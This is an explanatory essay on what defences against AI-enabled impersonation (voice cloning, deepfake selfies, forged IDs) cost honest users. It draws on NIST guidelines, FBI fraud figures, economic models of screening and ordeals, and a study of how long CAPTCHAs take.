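# The cost to honest users of defences against AI impersonation

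## What defensive friction is and why cheap AI impersonation adds to it

Defensive friction is the extra steps, delays and refusals that an institution imposes on everyone to stop impostors. An impostor is a person or program posing as someone else, or as a person who does not exist. Banks, tax offices, benefit agencies, employers and websites all impose this friction, and most of the people who meet it are honest users, meaning they are who they say they are and have a right to what they ask for. Defensive friction is not new, but since about 2023 AI tools have made it very cheap to produce a passable copy of a voice, a face or an identity card, and some institutions have responded by adding checks.

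In a composite example, a customer rings her bank to move some savings. For years she got through security by repeating a short phrase, which the bank's software compared with a stored recording of her voice. Now the agent tells her the bank no longer accepts voice as proof of identity. She has to open the app, photograph her driving licence and take a live selfie, turning her head when prompted. The licence is scuffed and the first scan fails. Bankers quoted in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* regard voice and video cloning as a threat and are working on stepped-up verification, and customers may already face checks such as selfie matching and video tests.

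When an institution withdraws voice recognition, honest callers first lose a convenience. Barclays' security step fell from 90 seconds to 10 when it gave voice recognition to its wealthy clients, a spokesperson told MoneySavingExpert (2016). The Australian Taxation Office's system cut the average enquiry by 48 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. Both institutions had a new system to promote, but the figures suggest that losing voice recognition adds about a minute to a call, before any time spent on a scan and a selfie.

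### How impersonation became cheap

Voice checks were the first identity checks to fail against cheap AI impersonation. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how, in 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account with a free cloning service and about five minutes of recorded speech. A Guardian Australia journalist then did much the same to Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, with a free tool and four minutes of audio, as Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports. Both men attacked their own accounts, so these tests don't show how often such attacks succeed. They do show that an attack can work with free software and a few minutes of speech, which many people have already put online. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave his opinion at a Federal Reserve event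 that AI had "defeated" voice identification at banks, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

Faked faces and documents followed. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns in *Gen AI fraud new accounts and takeovers* that fraudsters take photographs from investors' social media, again at no cost, and turn them into deepfake selfies. It also warns that they generate driving licences good enough to open a new account or take over an old one. An attacker can hold the fake up to a camera, or bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds forged video into the data stream between the phone and the server that does the comparison. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes injection combined with generative AI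 as an emerging threat to every type of remote identity check, including live video calls with a trained agent.

The low cost of these attacks is much better established than their frequency. The most dramatic numbers come from vendors. iProov, which sells face verification, counted 704% more face-swap attacks in the second half of 2023 than in the first, and a further 300% rise in 2024, figures repeated in NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance*. Without a starting count, the 704% rise could mean roughly 25 attacks becoming 200, or 25,000 becoming 200,000. iProov (2025) also argues that very few products can stop injected video, a warning that also helps it sell its own product. In the trade press, ABA Banking Journal (2026) gives similar industry figures, with synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions growing roughly twentyfold in 2024 and voice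 fraud of all kinds growing about 30% in 2025.

Official counts are less alarming. Of the 1,008,597 public complaints about internet crime in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364, or about 2.2%, are labelled as AI-related. They account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. Investment scams make up $632 million of that $893 million, while the much-discussed calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress make up a little over $5 million. The true numbers could be higher, since, as the FBI notes, many victims never learn that AI was involved, or lower, since the label covers any complaint that contains AI-related information.

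A bigger problem is that these figures mostly describe people whom a fraudster fooled, whereas a selfie check exists to stop a fraudster from fooling an institution. Identity theft is probably the closest category, and in 2025 it produced 460 AI-related complaints and $1.6 million in losses. On that evidence alone, tightening checks across the board would look excessive, but banks also watch for large single losses. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October 2026 that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. That is more than three times the losses US businesses reported to the FBI from AI-assisted email compromise in all of 2025.

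### What each check asks of the user

Institutions check identity at two moments. Identity proofing establishes who a new user is, usually from documents and a photograph. Authentication confirms that a returning user is the person already enrolled. The customer in the opening case used to authenticate in seconds, but her bank now makes her repeat something close to proofing.

The lightest check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle or behaviour test meant to tell people from programs, though programs now solve many of them. It takes a few seconds of attention and requires decent eyesight or hearing. It can also help the user. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lists a puzzle before login as one way to keep an attacker's wrong guesses from locking the real owner out.

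To pass a one-time code check, a user must still control the phone, email account or postal address the code is sent to, and must enter the code before it expires. Under the NIST rules for identity proofing, a code has at least six digits and expires after ten minutes if sent to a phone, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. Someone who has changed numbers or lives where the signal is poor can fail this check without making a mistake.

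The document scan with a selfie requires more of the user, who needs a current document in good condition, a working camera, light and a steady hand. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and compares its portrait with the selfie. A liveness check then tests whether the face belongs to a live person rather than a recording or a synthetic image. On a video call, an agent may ask the user to move an object between the camera and their face, because deepfake software can handle this poorly.

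In a call-back, the institution hangs up and rings the customer on a number it already holds. In a payment hold, it accepts the customer's identity but delays the payment while it investigates the transaction, which matters if the money is for rent or a house deposit. The last measure is a visit in person, which requires the customer to travel, keep to opening hours and take time off work.

These checks often come in stages, each more demanding than the last. MoneySavingExpert's *First Direct customers locked out of their bank accounts* (2016) describes how this worked at one British bank, years before anyone could clone a voice for free. A caller whom the voice system failed to recognise twice had to answer security questions, such as one about a recent transaction. A caller who could not answer them had to wait for a separate call from the bank or go to an HSBC branch. Some customers objected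 to giving security details to someone who had rung them, which was reasonable because an impostor's call begins the same way. The average delay is a poor measure of the burden, because most people pass the first check and lose only a few seconds, while a minority have to go through every stage.

### Errors and base rates

A face or voice comparison produces a score, and the institution picks a threshold above which it accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of honest attempts refused, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts accepted. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. NIST explains that designers usually favour security because a person wrongly turned away can often try again or use another method. The lower risk of impersonation therefore means extra attempts for some honest users.

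For face comparison in identity proofing, the standard by Temoshok and colleagues allows up to one false rejection in 100 and one false acceptance in 10,000. Automated document checks may reject up to 10% of genuine documents and accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones. A service at both false-rejection limits would turn away about 11 in 100 honest applicants at the first attempt (1 − 0.90 × 0.99, if the two errors are independent). These limits are not measured rates, and real systems may do much better.

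The number of honest people a check affects for each impostor it stops depends on the base rate, the share of all attempts that come from impostors. ABA Banking Journal reports an industry figure that banks flagged roughly one call in 750 as potentially fraudulent. Suppose, generously, that every flagged call came from an impostor. Of 750,000 calls, 1,000 would come from impostors and 749,000 from honest customers. A check that wrongly refuses 1% of honest callers would refuse 7,490 of them. Even if it also caught every impostor, it would turn away more than seven honest people for each one, and 88% of the people it refused would be honest. Since the check in this example already catches every impostor, the ratio would improve only if it wrongly refused fewer honest callers or if more of the calls came from impostors.

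### What honest users pay, and why it seldom shows

Verification takes time, which is its most obvious demand on users and the easiest to measure. Users may also lose wages or have to pay for a replacement licence, a newer phone or bus fares. The time, money, effort and travel together make up the verification burden, which falls even on people who pass.

Wrongful refusal is a different sort of harm, because patience may not overcome it. It includes the false decline, in which a genuine payment is refused because it looked fraudulent. Exclusion goes further, because an honest user loses the service altogether, whether by being refused, giving up or never applying. Temoshok and colleagues list people who may be unable to prove their identity in the usual way, among them disabled and older people, people who are homeless or have no bank account, disaster victims and victims of identity theft.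 The fifth harm is lost trust, as when a customer comes to resent a bank that treats her as a suspect, or stops believing genuine calls from it.

Little of this appears in the accounts of the institution that imposes the check. Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than the party who chose the measure, as when a customer loses an afternoon to her bank's checks. The bank does see its own fraud losses and staff hours, and it can publish estimates of the fraud it prevents. HSBC UK (2021), for example, credited its voice system with stopping £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year. Honest callers who were refused are much harder to count, because the bank refused them when it could not tell that they were honest. People who give up halfway, or never start, are even harder to count.

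The same check can also block complaints, so they may not fill the gap. In *DRN-5929733*, a case before Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer who could not pass First Direct's verification blamed its voice recognition, which he believed struggled with regional accents. The bank replied that it could not deal with his complaint because it could not verify him. The ombudsman's investigator agreed to consider the complaint but did not recommend upholding it. The case shows how a possible false rejection can be left out of a bank's own complaint figures, but it is not evidence that the software mishandles accents.

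### Which checks tightened because of AI

Some new checks have causes other than AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the added friction is due to AI impersonation. Ordinary fraud can still lead an organisation to tighten its logins. New Zealand's Inland Revenue added security measures after an attack on about 300 taxpayers' accounts, and in *Two step verification helps contain cyber attack* it blamed people who had used the same password on less secure sites. Financial firms also have a legal duty, known as KYC (know your customer), to identify their customers and watch for suspicious activity, with or without deepfakes. A bank that closes branches or cuts call centre staff also pushes customers towards automated checks, and it looks better if it cites AI fraud as the reason rather than savings.

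The best evidence that AI caused the friction is therefore a statement from an institution or standard-setter that it made a particular change because of AI. Studies of checks built against older fraud still help show how a selfie scan or a payment hold affects honest people, but they cannot show how much of that friction AI has caused.

The clearest such statement is in the fourth revision of the NIST guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (July 2025), which US federal agencies follow and private firms may adopt. NIST's *Let's get digital updated digital identity guidelines are here* lists controls against injection attacks and "deep fakes" among the main changes. In the detailed text, Temoshok and colleagues name generative AI as the threat and require remote identity services to look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera program or a jailbroken phone. Services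 must also analyse every submitted image and video for traces of manipulation, and measure how often that analysis wrongly flags genuine media.

Some honest people will trigger these controls, for instance because they run virtual camera software for work calls. The standard requires services to analyse submissions for forgery, but only recommends manual review of the errors this analysis makes. It also recommends, but does not require, a "trusted referee", a trained person who can decide the case of someone who fails the normal route. Services must offer some form of redress that applicants can easily find and use.

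In the same revision, NIST bans voice comparison for authentication but gives no reason specific to voice, so it is less clear here whether cloning prompted the ban. NIST's general argument for limiting biometrics is that bodily traits are not secrets, that others can often obtain them online without consent, and that the usual error rates don't account for active impersonation. Cheap cloning makes all of these problems worse, but the argument would have held without it.

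Banks' motive for moving away from voice verification is clearer than the evidence that they are doing so. In the same month as the Fideuram report, Italian banks explained their countermeasures against cloned voices to Il Sole 24 Ore for *Voice cloning e banche* (2026). But PLANADVISER says that TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower use voice-based tools to verify identity, and that adoption in the retirement industry is growing. In 2026 HSBC's *Voice ID* page still invited British customers to enrol, and Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* still let American customers access their accounts on some of its phone lines with the phrase "At Schwab, my voice is my password."

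## Economic theory: how strict a check should be and who pays for it

NIST has ruled out voice comparison for authentication, but HSBC and Schwab still use it. Economic theory can help work out which choice costs people more. Much of that theory goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which analysed a used-car market where sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not.

In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At any other price, the average car on offer is also worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer.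 No cars sell, and the loss averages half a unit of value per car.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives away as well as the money that buyers lose to cheats. Impersonation can also drive away legitimate business. If a bank stops taking large transfers by phone because it can't tell customers from cloned voices, the customers who relied on the phone lose a service but aren't counted as fraud victims. Akerlof also mentions a milder burden, the work of verification, which falls on honest merchants' customers too. Households in India had to pick through rice from the local bazaar to remove stones that someone had added on purpose, matched to the grains in colour and shape.

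Akerlof's used-car example has no inspections. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) adds a check to a similar market, in which AI agents advertise their skills to other programs. A genuine provider may pay something to pass the check, and a pretender pays that plus an extra amount. Trust returns only if the extra amount is more than the pretender gains by lying. If identity checks work the same way, honest users pay even when the check succeeds, and cheap AI weakens the check by reducing the extra amount an impostor has to pay.

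### What one attempt costs

A check is worth having when the fraud it prevents outweighs everything else it costs. For a single attempt to get through, the expected cost to everyone involved is

C = (1 − p)(k + aL) + p·b·D + m

Here p is the base rate, k is the burden on an honest user, a is the false rejection rate and L is the loss to a person wrongly refused. The false acceptance rate is b, D is the damage done by each impostor who gets in, and m is the institution's cost per attempt. Every honest user bears k, and a fraction a of them also lose L.

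With no check, k, a and m are all zero and every impostor gets in, so the cost is simply pD. The check therefore pays when

(1 − p)(k + aL) + m < p(1 − b)D

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a bank requires a selfie check for a million attempts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) come from impostors. The check takes ten minutes, which at $20 an hour makes k about $3.33. It catches 95% of impostors and refuses 10.5% of honest users, a rate taken from controlled tests of identity checks on genuine people. A wrongful refusal costs the customer $100, an accepted impostor does $5,000 of damage, and running the check costs the bank nothing.

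The check stops 950 impostors and refuses about 104,900 honest people, or roughly 110 for each impostor stopped. It prevents $4.75 million of fraud, but honest users lose $13.8 million, about three quarters of it through wrongful refusals. Doing nothing would have cost $5 million. The check would save more than it costs only if impostors made up more than about 0.29% of attempts.

If deepfakes improve and the same check catches only 30% of impostors, it still annoys and refuses just as many honest people, so the break-even base rate rises to about 0.91%. Cheap AI strengthens the case for stricter checks, because more attacks raise the base rate, but it also strengthens the case for dropping a check, because better fakes make it less useful. In this example, attacks would have to more than triple to make up for the lower catch rate. A bank that responds to deepfakes by applying an ageing selfie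 check to more people could easily make matters worse.

| Assumptions | The check pays if impostors make up more than |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.29% of attempts |
| It catches 30% of impostors instead of 95% | 0.91% |
| A wrongful refusal costs $10 instead of $100 | 0.09% |
| An accepted impostor does $50,000 of damage instead of $5,000 | 0.03% |

The last two rows suggest remedies other than a better detector. If the bank corrects wrongful refusals quickly enough to cut their cost to $10 each, the original check saves more than it costs even at a base rate of 0.1%. The bank could also reserve the check for large transfers, although a refusal may then cost an honest customer far more than $100.

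The bank also has to decide where to set the check's threshold. The check takes ten minutes at any setting, so the choice depends only on the errors. With the starting figures, an accepted impostor does 50 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, so a stricter setting is worthwhile as long as it refuses fewer than 50 more honest people for each extra impostor it stops. That number usually grows as the threshold rises, because the bank refuses the most suspicious cases first and quite ordinary ones later.

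The weakest part of this arithmetic is the fixed base rate. Impostors go where they expect to succeed, so dropping a check may attract more of them. In the starting case, the check and the fraud it misses together cost about $14.1 million, roughly what 2,800 impostors would cost without the check. If dropping the check would raise the number of impostors from 1,000 to more than 2,800, the bank should keep the check. The bank can't tell from its current fraud figures how many impostors there would be without the check, because the check already reduces those figures. The formula also counts a dollar lost by a benefit claimant the same as a dollar lost by a bank, which many people would reject.

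### Why institutions check too much or too little

External costs change the point at which a bank wants a check. Suppose it bears a share s of the damage from fraud and a share t of honest users' costs, perhaps because some of them take their business elsewhere. If running the check is free, the bank will want it when

p/(1 − p) > (t/s) × (k + aL)/((1 − b)D)

When t is smaller than s, the bank will check too much. If it bears all of the fraud losses but only a tenth of honest users' costs, its break-even base rate falls from 0.29% to 0.03%. In the starting case, checking would save the bank $4.75 million in fraud and cost it $1.4 million, while customers would bear the other $12.4 million. The computer scientist Cormac Herley applied similar reasoning to security advice, which takes up users' time rather than the advisers'.

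Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, prove a version of this result for hiring. In their model, an employer can see each applicant's credentials but has to judge other qualities from cover letters and take-home assignments, which applicants can embellish. Some applicants can do this much more easily than others, and AI can widen the gap. As the gap grows, the employer learns less and less from the letters and assignments about who would do the job well, and the best policy for society comes close to hiring on credentials alone.

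An employer who ignores applicants' effort has no particular reason to stop asking for the letters, though. Qian and Yu show that the effort applicants waste can approach the full value of getting the job. Dropping the requirement would then help applicants and barely change who gets hired. Their proof assumes that, among people with similar credentials, skill at embellishing is unrelated to ability at the job. They acknowledge evidence that AI writing help benefits weaker applicants most, which could make that assumption false. Their model also concerns how good applicants are and doesn't include impersonation. Still, a bank similarly lacks an incentive to remove a selfie check that no longer stops impostors.

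The opposite problem arises when someone else bears the fraud losses. A bank that bears a tenth of the fraud losses but half of honest users' costs won't want the check until impostors make up about 1.4% of attempts, nearly five times the level at which it starts to benefit society. Rules on who must reimburse fraud victims change that threshold by changing the bank's share of the losses. *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (2018) argues that most businesses have very little incentive to refuse personal data they can't verify, and that governments or regulators should make them do so. For example, a lender that opens an account for an impostor leaves the person impersonated to do much of the clearing up.

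Firms may also protect too little because they depend on each other. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) illustrate this with two airlines, each deciding whether to spend 185 on screening its own passengers' bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of those bags. It also has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous bag to the other airline, which has no time to inspect transferred luggage. The numbers are unrealistically large to make the incentives easy to see.

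| Expected cost to one airline | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening is the cheaper choice for an airline if the other airline also screens. If the other doesn't, screening still leaves it with an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, so screening costs slightly more overall than not screening. Both airlines can therefore get stuck not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, when screening would have cost them 185 each. In a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the rest, Kunreuther and Heal find that the incentive to protect any one machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

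Identity checks depend on each other in a similar way. An impostor who persuades a phone company to move a customer's number to a new handset can receive her bank's one-time codes, so the bank relies on the phone company's checks as well as its own. The phone company may lose nothing when the impostor empties her bank account.

In the airline example, a fine of just over 5 for failing to screen would make both airlines screen. Making each airline liable for harm to the other would also work, as would an industry association that refused to deal with airlines that don't screen. Kunreuther and Heal are less hopeful about liability in practice, because someone has to prove where the harm began. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, investigators took many months of forensic work to trace the bag that held the bomb. Tracing a fraud to the company that first accepted a fake licence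 could be just as hard.

These airlines also pay for their own screening. A bank that can pass most of the burden to its customers has less reason to limit its checks. The two biases may therefore offset each other, but they would cancel out only by luck.

In October 2015, the big card networks in the United States shifted liability for counterfeit fraud in shops to whichever of the merchant and the card issuer had failed to adopt chip cards. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in-person card fraud fell by about a fifth, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. A comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the liability rule from everything else that changed. The total also covers only fraud committed in person, so any fraud that moved online would appear as a reduction.

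### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Economists call this movement "displacement". Kunreuther and Heal illustrate it with a burglar who picks one of ten identical houses at random. If one owner installs a perfect alarm and puts up a sign, her risk falls from one in ten to zero, and each neighbour's risk rises from one in ten to one in nine. The neighbourhood still suffers one burglary, and her neighbours now have more reason to buy alarms.

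A selfie check that every fraudster knows about is like the alarm with a sign, because it may send impostors to another bank or to the same bank's phone line. The prevented damage in the formula should include only fraud that doesn't reappear elsewhere. If half of the fraud that the bank stops succeeds elsewhere, the break-even base rate in the starting case doubles to about 0.58%, although the bank would still record the full saving in its own figures.

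Hidden precautions work differently because criminals can't tell who has taken them. LoJack, a concealed device that helps police find a stolen car, therefore makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt, who found that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack could bring society up to 15 times what it cost, with less than a tenth of the benefit going to the car's owner. Banks that look for fraud in the background may get some of the same deterrent effect. They would also spare honest users the ten minutes, though not the wrongful refusals.

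Displacement is hard to measure. The burglar example assumes that the burglar will always find another house, but some fraudsters will give up, especially if the remaining targets yield less money. Identity checks are far from perfect, so universal adoption would not end fraud in the way that a perfect alarm in every house would end burglary.

### Hurdles as a way of sorting people

The formula treats the honest user's ten minutes as pure waste. Some economists argue that a burden can itself be useful, because people who have little to gain won't put up with it. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a burden whose only function is to qualify someone for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz, writing about the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples.

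Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain only 10. An ordeal that would reduce each person's well-being by 11 units will deter the second person and leave the first with a net gain of 89, without the agency needing to know who would gain more.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also show that a restriction can leave the intended recipient better off. In their example, a government taxes a high earner to help a low earner but can see only their incomes. The high earner might therefore work less and pose as poor, which would make him what they call an impostor. If the low earner can work as much as she likes, the government can pay her at most 1.25 without tempting the high earner to pose. If it pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, posing becomes less attractive and the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner then works less than she would choose to,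 but her well-being rises from 3.454 to 3.500. A bank customer might benefit similarly if a tedious check let the bank offer her a higher payment limit.

The argument depends on the hurdle burdening impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help, and Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any workable set of restrictions will deny some people who should qualify. The argument applies poorly to identity fraud. In the starting case, an impostor gets through 5% of the time and takes $5,000, so each attempt is worth $250 to him on average. Ten minutes of form-filling won't deter him, but it might deter an honest person claiming a small refund. If AI raises his success rate to 70%, an attempt is worth $3,500, and software can fill in the form. Requiring a visit in person is a stronger deterrent, because he risks arrest and can visit only one branch at a time. But a visit is also a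 far greater burden on honest users than a form.

Even a hurdle that puts off the right people may add nothing to the tools an institution already has. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) considers a government that can use both taxes and ordeals, and proves that an ordeal is worth adding only if it sorts people in the right direction and also makes the tax better at telling them apart. Without that second effect, the government does at least as well with the tax alone. A bank that already has payment limits and fraud monitoring could reasonably ask whether another form would make those tools better at telling impostors from honest customers.

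In *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) treat the burden as a side effect of trying to make accurate decisions. They model an agency that chooses how closely to examine each claim. Closer examination can direct benefits more accurately, but it makes the programme more complex, so some eligible people never apply. The agency can therefore reduce its recorded errors while excluding eligible people, because those who never apply don't appear in its records.

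According to Kleven and Kopczuk, even the best programme a government can design is highly complex, has incomplete take-up, and produces both wrongful rejections and wrongful awards. An agency is therefore not necessarily badly run because some eligible people miss out. Critics would need to show that a simpler process would do more good than harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven and Kopczuk (2008) also find that the size of a benefit generally screens people better than complexity or eligibility rules do, so a government may do best to pay more than the minimum it wants to guarantee. That advice is risky where impersonation is the problem, because a larger payment also attracts more impostors.

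Evidence from American disability benefits suggests that a hurdle can deter qualified applicants more than unqualified ones. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of Social Security Administration field offices where people could get help with their applications. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly deterred people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients should have fallen by less than applications. The closures most affected applicants with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. Nobody designed these closures to catch impostors, so the percentages can't be applied to identity checks, but the findings undermine the assumption that the people who give up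 are the ones who needed the money least.

### What recent models of cheap AI cover

Several economists have modelled how checking changes when AI makes imitation easy. Most of them, including Qian and Yu, study checks on the quality of a person's work rather than on the person's identity.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes that applicants have either high or low ability and try to prove their ability to a checker who can't see how they produced their work. They can submit polished writing, which AI helps with, or do something like a supervised work trial, which it doesn't. The checker can offer only a limited amount of supervised work. AI saves low-ability applicants more effort than high-ability ones, and a company sells it for a membership fee plus a price per use.

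His main result is that AI can leave people worse off even when the checker still identifies every able applicant correctly. Suppose, in a simplified example with numbers that are not Vaccari's, that being taken for an able applicant is worth 8. Without AI, each unit of quality costs a weak applicant 2 and an able one 1. The able applicant has to produce 4 units, because matching that would cost a weak one the full 8. With AI, the cost per unit falls to 0.8 for the weak applicant and 0.7 for the able one. The able applicant now has to produce 10 units to stand out, so her total cost rises from 4 to 7 even though each unit costs her less.

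Vaccari also finds that the checker may invest too much or too little in supervised trials, because it considers accuracy and its own costs but not applicants' effort. It may expand testing for a small gain in accuracy that creates a lot of extra work for applicants, or reject an expansion that would save them effort but not improve its own decisions. More supervised testing can even leave the checker knowing less, because the AI company may respond by selling to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) reports a related result from a model without AI. For some ranges of costs, cheaper checking leads the sender to stop separating good cases from bad ones, and both sides end up worse off even though the receivers check more often.

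*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the broadest of these papers, compares the cost of getting AI to do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. It assumes that the cost of using AI keeps falling exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. If so, AI will do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Companies will find it profitable to use some of that work anyway, and other people will bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink as AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to learn the work.

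Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption about human time, which suits a lawyer reviewing a long contract better than a selfie check, where software makes most of the decisions in seconds. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because the two may share the same blind spots, and this applies to selfie-check software too. But they are concerned with whether AI has done its work properly, where the scarce time is the checker's. In an identity check, a large part of the burden falls on the person being checked.

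Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, come closer to counting that sort of cost, but for readers of online content. They assume that AI can replace people in producing poor content but that good content still needs skilled workers, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of poor content more. Each reader decides whether to pay to check what she reads. Her checking also helps other readers, who don't pay her for it, so readers as a group check too little. Zhang and Zhang don't model identity, but a bank that shares information about known fakes with its competitors helps them in a similar way.

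Two other papers do deal with identity, in the form of a single attacker who runs many accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that charge for each account by requiring something such as a verified phone number. An attacker can often use one number for several accounts. Suppose a number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents. An honest user with one account pays $1.10, while an attacker who runs five accounts on one number pays 30 cents per account. If the price of a number rises by $1, the honest user pays $1 more and the attacker pays only 20 cents more per account.

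That example uses invented prices, but using published ones, Maleki and colleagues found that assuming a separate phone number for every account overstates the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They recommend limiting how many accounts can share a number. A tight enough limit removes the attacker's savings from reusing numbers without raising the price for someone with one account, although it could shut out members of a family who share a phone. They also mention an older proposal to reduce spam by requiring computers to do some work before sending each email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that it would fail, because spammers could use large numbers of hijacked machines, and requiring enough work to deter them would burden legitimate senders too.

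*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) tries to limit fake accounts by requiring human attention, which is harder to share. Each account must pass a new task in every time window, and one person can complete only so many tasks per window. The paper proves that the number of people an attacker needs then grows in proportion to the number of fake accounts he keeps active. The proof assumes that programs almost never pass the tasks. If AI learns to pass them, the attacker can replace his workers with software, while honest users still have to complete a task in every window.

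## Time accounts: CAPTCHAs and security advice

Even a short task takes a lot of time in total when enough people have to do it. Researchers usually estimate the cost by multiplying the time per task by the number of tasks, then multiplying the resulting hours by a wage. If ten million people each spend six seconds a day on a puzzle, together they lose about 16,700 hours a day. At $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, that comes to about $44 million a year. The time per task is fairly easy to measure, but the number of tasks is often a guess. The wage is a convention, because hardly anyone would have earned money in those six seconds.

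### A minute a day reading web addresses

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) used this method to argue that it is rational for people to ignore security advice. One of its examples was phishing, in which a fraudulent website imitates a real one to collect passwords. Experts told people to look for misspelt web addresses. Fraudsters then put the correct company name in a different part of the address, so people also had to learn which part mattered. The advice needed exceptions too, since some real banks used addresses that didn't contain their names.

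Herley supposed that each of the 180 million adults then online in the United States spent a minute a day on this. He valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage:

180,000,000 × $14.50 × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

He and a colleague had earlier put annual US phishing losses at $60 million. The advice would therefore cost about 265 times as much as the fraud, even if it prevented all of it. Divided among 180 million people, the losses came to 33 cents each. At $14.50 an hour, that pays for less than a minute and a half of attention a year. (Herley gives 2.6 minutes, because he switches to the single minimum wage for this step.)

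The $60 million excludes the time victims spend clearing up. Herley cites a rate at which 0.37% of users, or about 666,000 people, fall for phishing each year. If each lost ten hours, a figure he uses in another example, their time would be worth about $97 million. Total harm would then be $157 million, still about 1% of the cost of the advice.

As with a bank's fraud figures, the recorded losses are lower because some people were already being careful. But spending a minute a day on security advice would be worth it only if losses without that care were about a hundred times higher. Herley's $15.9 billion is what the advice would have cost if people had followed it, and his point was that most didn't.

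His conclusion holds less clearly for internet crime today. At his figures for population and wages, each second of daily vigilance costs about $265 million a year. The $20.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would justify up to 79 seconds a day, if those seconds prevented every loss. The $893 million that the FBI labelled AI-related would justify only about 3.4 seconds. Even allowing for unreported losses, advice about cloned voices and deepfakes would have to be very quick to follow, or apply only at risky moments such as a large transfer.

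### How long a CAPTCHA takes

People can ignore security advice, but they have to complete a CAPTCHA to use the website behind it. Most of the burden falls on visitors rather than the website, because it takes up their time. The most common kind is Google's reCAPTCHA. In version 2, the user ticks a box, and Google's software uses cookies and other browser data to determine whether to show a picture puzzle as well.

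For *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, presented in February 2025, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik timed people solving reCAPTCHAs they had added to the account creation and password recovery pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine. The study ran for about 13 months in 2022 and 2023, according to their 2023 preprint, *Dazed & Confused*. Users didn't know they were taking part until the researchers told them afterwards. They had to log in to the university's network before they could take part, so nearly all of them must have been real people.

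After cleaning the data, the researchers had 9,141 solved challenges, nearly all from 3,625 identifiable users. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and the picture version 10.3 seconds. Google doesn't tell website owners which users saw pictures, so Searles and colleagues assumed the fastest 80% of times were for checkboxes, in line with the totals on Google's dashboard. The mean across all challenges, 3.53 seconds, doesn't depend on that assumption.

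The dashboard recorded 9,538 sessions, and the checkbox alone was enough in 7,629 of them. Google's software required more evidence from about one genuine user in five. By the researchers' breakdown, these users accounted for about 58% of the total time spent. Almost all of them eventually passed, since only 19 sessions failed.

Practice reduced the average checkbox time slightly, from 2.02 seconds on a user's first attempt to 1.56 on the tenth. First-year students took 5.15 seconds over the whole test, compared with 2.85 for final-year students. Of the 800 users invited to a follow-up survey, 108 completed it. About 41% of the respondents who had solved picture challenges called them annoying or very annoying.

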